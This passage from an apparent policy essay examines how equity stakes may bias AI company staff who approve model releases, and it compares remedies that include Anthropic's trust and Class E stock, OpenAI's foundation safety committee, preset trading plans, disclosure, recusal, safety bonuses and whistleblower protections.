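Class E stock is harder to assess because sources describe the staff vote differently. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), says staff vote on specified protections. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, a Reuters story in Business Standard (2026), relayed an earlier report that staff votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

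If he is right, Class E may give people with a financial stake more power over the decision, even though the stock itself pays nothing. Its holders also own options and RSUs worth about $227 billion. They could join the founders, who hold about $140 billion more at the offer price, to overrule the trustees, the only people at the top of the company who are meant to have no money in it. The arrangement might still be useful if the trustees proved careless or hostile to the company's mission.

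Critics also question how independent the trustees are. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. Frazier called the system "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four trustees in October 2026 were a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Also in October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the trust, because outsiders could not tell how shareholders might dissolve it.

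Others think people without a financial stake are too free to do damage. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever owned, "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove its members. Seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried's point applies to Anthropic's trustees too, because they would lose no money if a foolish delay cost shareholders billions. But the same argument would apply to judges, who don't pay the damages they award.

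### What OpenAI's directors may own

OpenAI tried a different rule in 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in that business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission. This form of recusal depends on someone noticing the conflict. The rule also covered only the board, not the hundreds of employees with equity whose threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023.

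Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. These terms are in an agreement with California's attorney general, which also says that the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

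That last term limits what directors may take into account but doesn't stop them from owning shares. A director who sincerely thinks she is considering only the mission could still be biased by her shares, and nobody could prove she had broken the rule.

Many people also sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap in two cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote there.

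OpenAI's committee has the power to stop a release, but it belongs to the foundation, which owns 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $220 billion at the August 2026 valuation, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation $22 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trust has no such financial interest, but it also has no explicit power to stop a release.

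### Preset trading plans

A researcher who tests models may find it harder to sell her shares than her colleagues do. US law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and an unpublished test result could easily count as such information. The people with the most direct knowledge of the risks may therefore have to keep the largest stakes.

Preset trading plans let a researcher sell shares even after she learns of an alarming result. While she has no inside information, she gives a broker fixed instructions, such as selling $500,000 of shares on the first trading day of each month. The sales then go ahead whatever she later learns, and she has a defence against a charge of insider trading. Ordinary employees must wait 30 days before the first sale, while directors and senior officers must wait at least 90 days, and up to 120. US regulators introduced these waits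 in 2022, after evidence that some executives had set up plans shortly before bad news.

An employee with $10 million of vested shares could set up a trading plan that sells $500,000 worth each month. If the price doesn't change, she would have $5 million of those shares left after ten months and none after twenty. But new shares keep vesting, and she can cancel the plan if she learns of good news. A company could make such plans compulsory for anyone who judges releases and forbid cancellation. Employees would probably object to losing control of their savings, especially if they expected the price to rise. These plans can do little at a private company, where nobody can sell until the next tender offer.

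When an ethics rule requires a US government official to sell shares, she can obtain a certificate that lets her postpone the capital gains tax if she moves the money into government bonds or a broad fund. Employees of AI companies have no equivalent, so an evaluator who sells shares to remove a conflict of interest pays the same tax as someone who sells for any other reason.

### Disclosure and recusal

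Employees could be allowed to keep their shares but required to disclose them. Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a researcher running one of their trials holds more than $50,000 of the company's listed shares, or any shares if the company is unlisted. The FDA can then examine the researcher's data more closely or ask for another study. The average Anthropic employee's options and RSUs are worth more than 850 times the $50,000 threshold.

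An AI company could state, in the safety report for each model, how much equity the people who approved the model held. Broad bands such as "$1 million to $10 million" would give readers most of what they need. Staff could reasonably object that disclosure would invade their privacy and might make them targets for criminals. A company could reduce that danger by publishing only a group total, without names. Disclosure might also do harm, since advisers in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment gave more inflated advice when they had to disclose their incentive.

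Judges and regulators follow stricter rules. A US federal judge must withdraw from a case if she knows that she, her spouse or a child living with her has a financial interest, "however small", in one of the parties. Shares held through an ordinary investment fund don't count. Employees of the Food and Drug Administration generally can't own shares in the drug companies it regulates.

Such rules need enforcement. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal found that 131 federal judges had broken the law by hearing cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. Many said they had not known about the holdings or had misunderstood the rule. The following year Congress required judges to report their share trades promptly and required the reports to be posted online.

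Recusal is difficult inside an AI company because nearly everyone is a shareholder. A court can give a case to another judge, but if every Anthropic employee with equity withdrew from a release decision, there might be nobody left who understood the model. Recusal therefore works only alongside another rule, such as paying a few evaluators in cash instead of equity or having outside experts decide.

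### Bonuses for safety

A company could pay people for safety instead of removing money from the decision. Microsoft began linking part of its top executives' pay to security goals in 2024, after serious breaches of its systems. An AI company might pay a bonus for completing tests before each launch or fixing faults that outsiders report.

Safety bonuses reward results that a company can count, but the worst accidents are too rare to give a useful count. Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people, because its overall accident figures had been good. An AI company could also have an excellent record on small incidents before a disaster.

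Delaying the payment would help with some dangers. If evaluators received their bonus five years after a release, and only if the model had caused no serious harm, they would have a reason to look for problems that emerge slowly. But a $500,000 safety bonus would hardly influence an executive with $100 million of shares, because she loses $10 million when the price falls 10%. And no bonus, however long delayed, can reward someone for preventing human extinction more than her own survival does.

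Some people have proposed shares that pay out only if AI turns out to benefit the world safely. Someone would have to decide whether that had happened, and thousands of shareholders would want them to say yes so that the shares paid out.

### Protection for people who speak up

Whistleblower laws address the risk of being fired, which gives most employees a stronger reason to keep quiet than the share price does. They also limit secrecy agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024.

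California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. Large AI companies must also offer an anonymous way to report internally.

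This law would not protect a salesperson who came across the same evidence, though other Californian law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. The act also doesn't cover warnings to journalists, so it would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo's freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, which he refused to sign away.

US federal law mostly protects people who report that a company deceived investors. Employees of listed companies can challenge a dismissal for reporting securities fraud, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed. A company also can't use a contract to stop anyone from going to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. On a $100 million penalty that is $10 million to $30 million, which for many employees would replace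 their unvested shares. But a company that tells investors honestly about a reckless plan has not deceived them, and an employee who reports the plan gets no award.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety, even when no law has been broken. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away.

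In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

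These laws can make up for lost equity only if courts award it, and a case may take years. Suppose the selfish employee has a $10 million unvested stake, and objecting to a release carries a 1% chance of delaying it and a 5% chance of getting her dismissed. If the release would raise her own risk of death by 20 percentage points, objecting is worth about $18,400 to her, against an expected loss of $500,000. It would make sense for her to object only if she expected to recover more than 96% of her equity.

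A contract could protect her more reliably. The open letter of June 2024 asked companies not to threaten *vested* benefits, but much of what an employee stands to lose is unvested. A company could promise that if it dismisses an employee within two years of her filing a safety report, her equity will keep vesting unless an independent arbitrator finds serious misconduct. Managers might fear that poor performers would file reports to protect their shares. The employee would also still own shares in the company, which would give her a financial reason to hope that her report was wrong.
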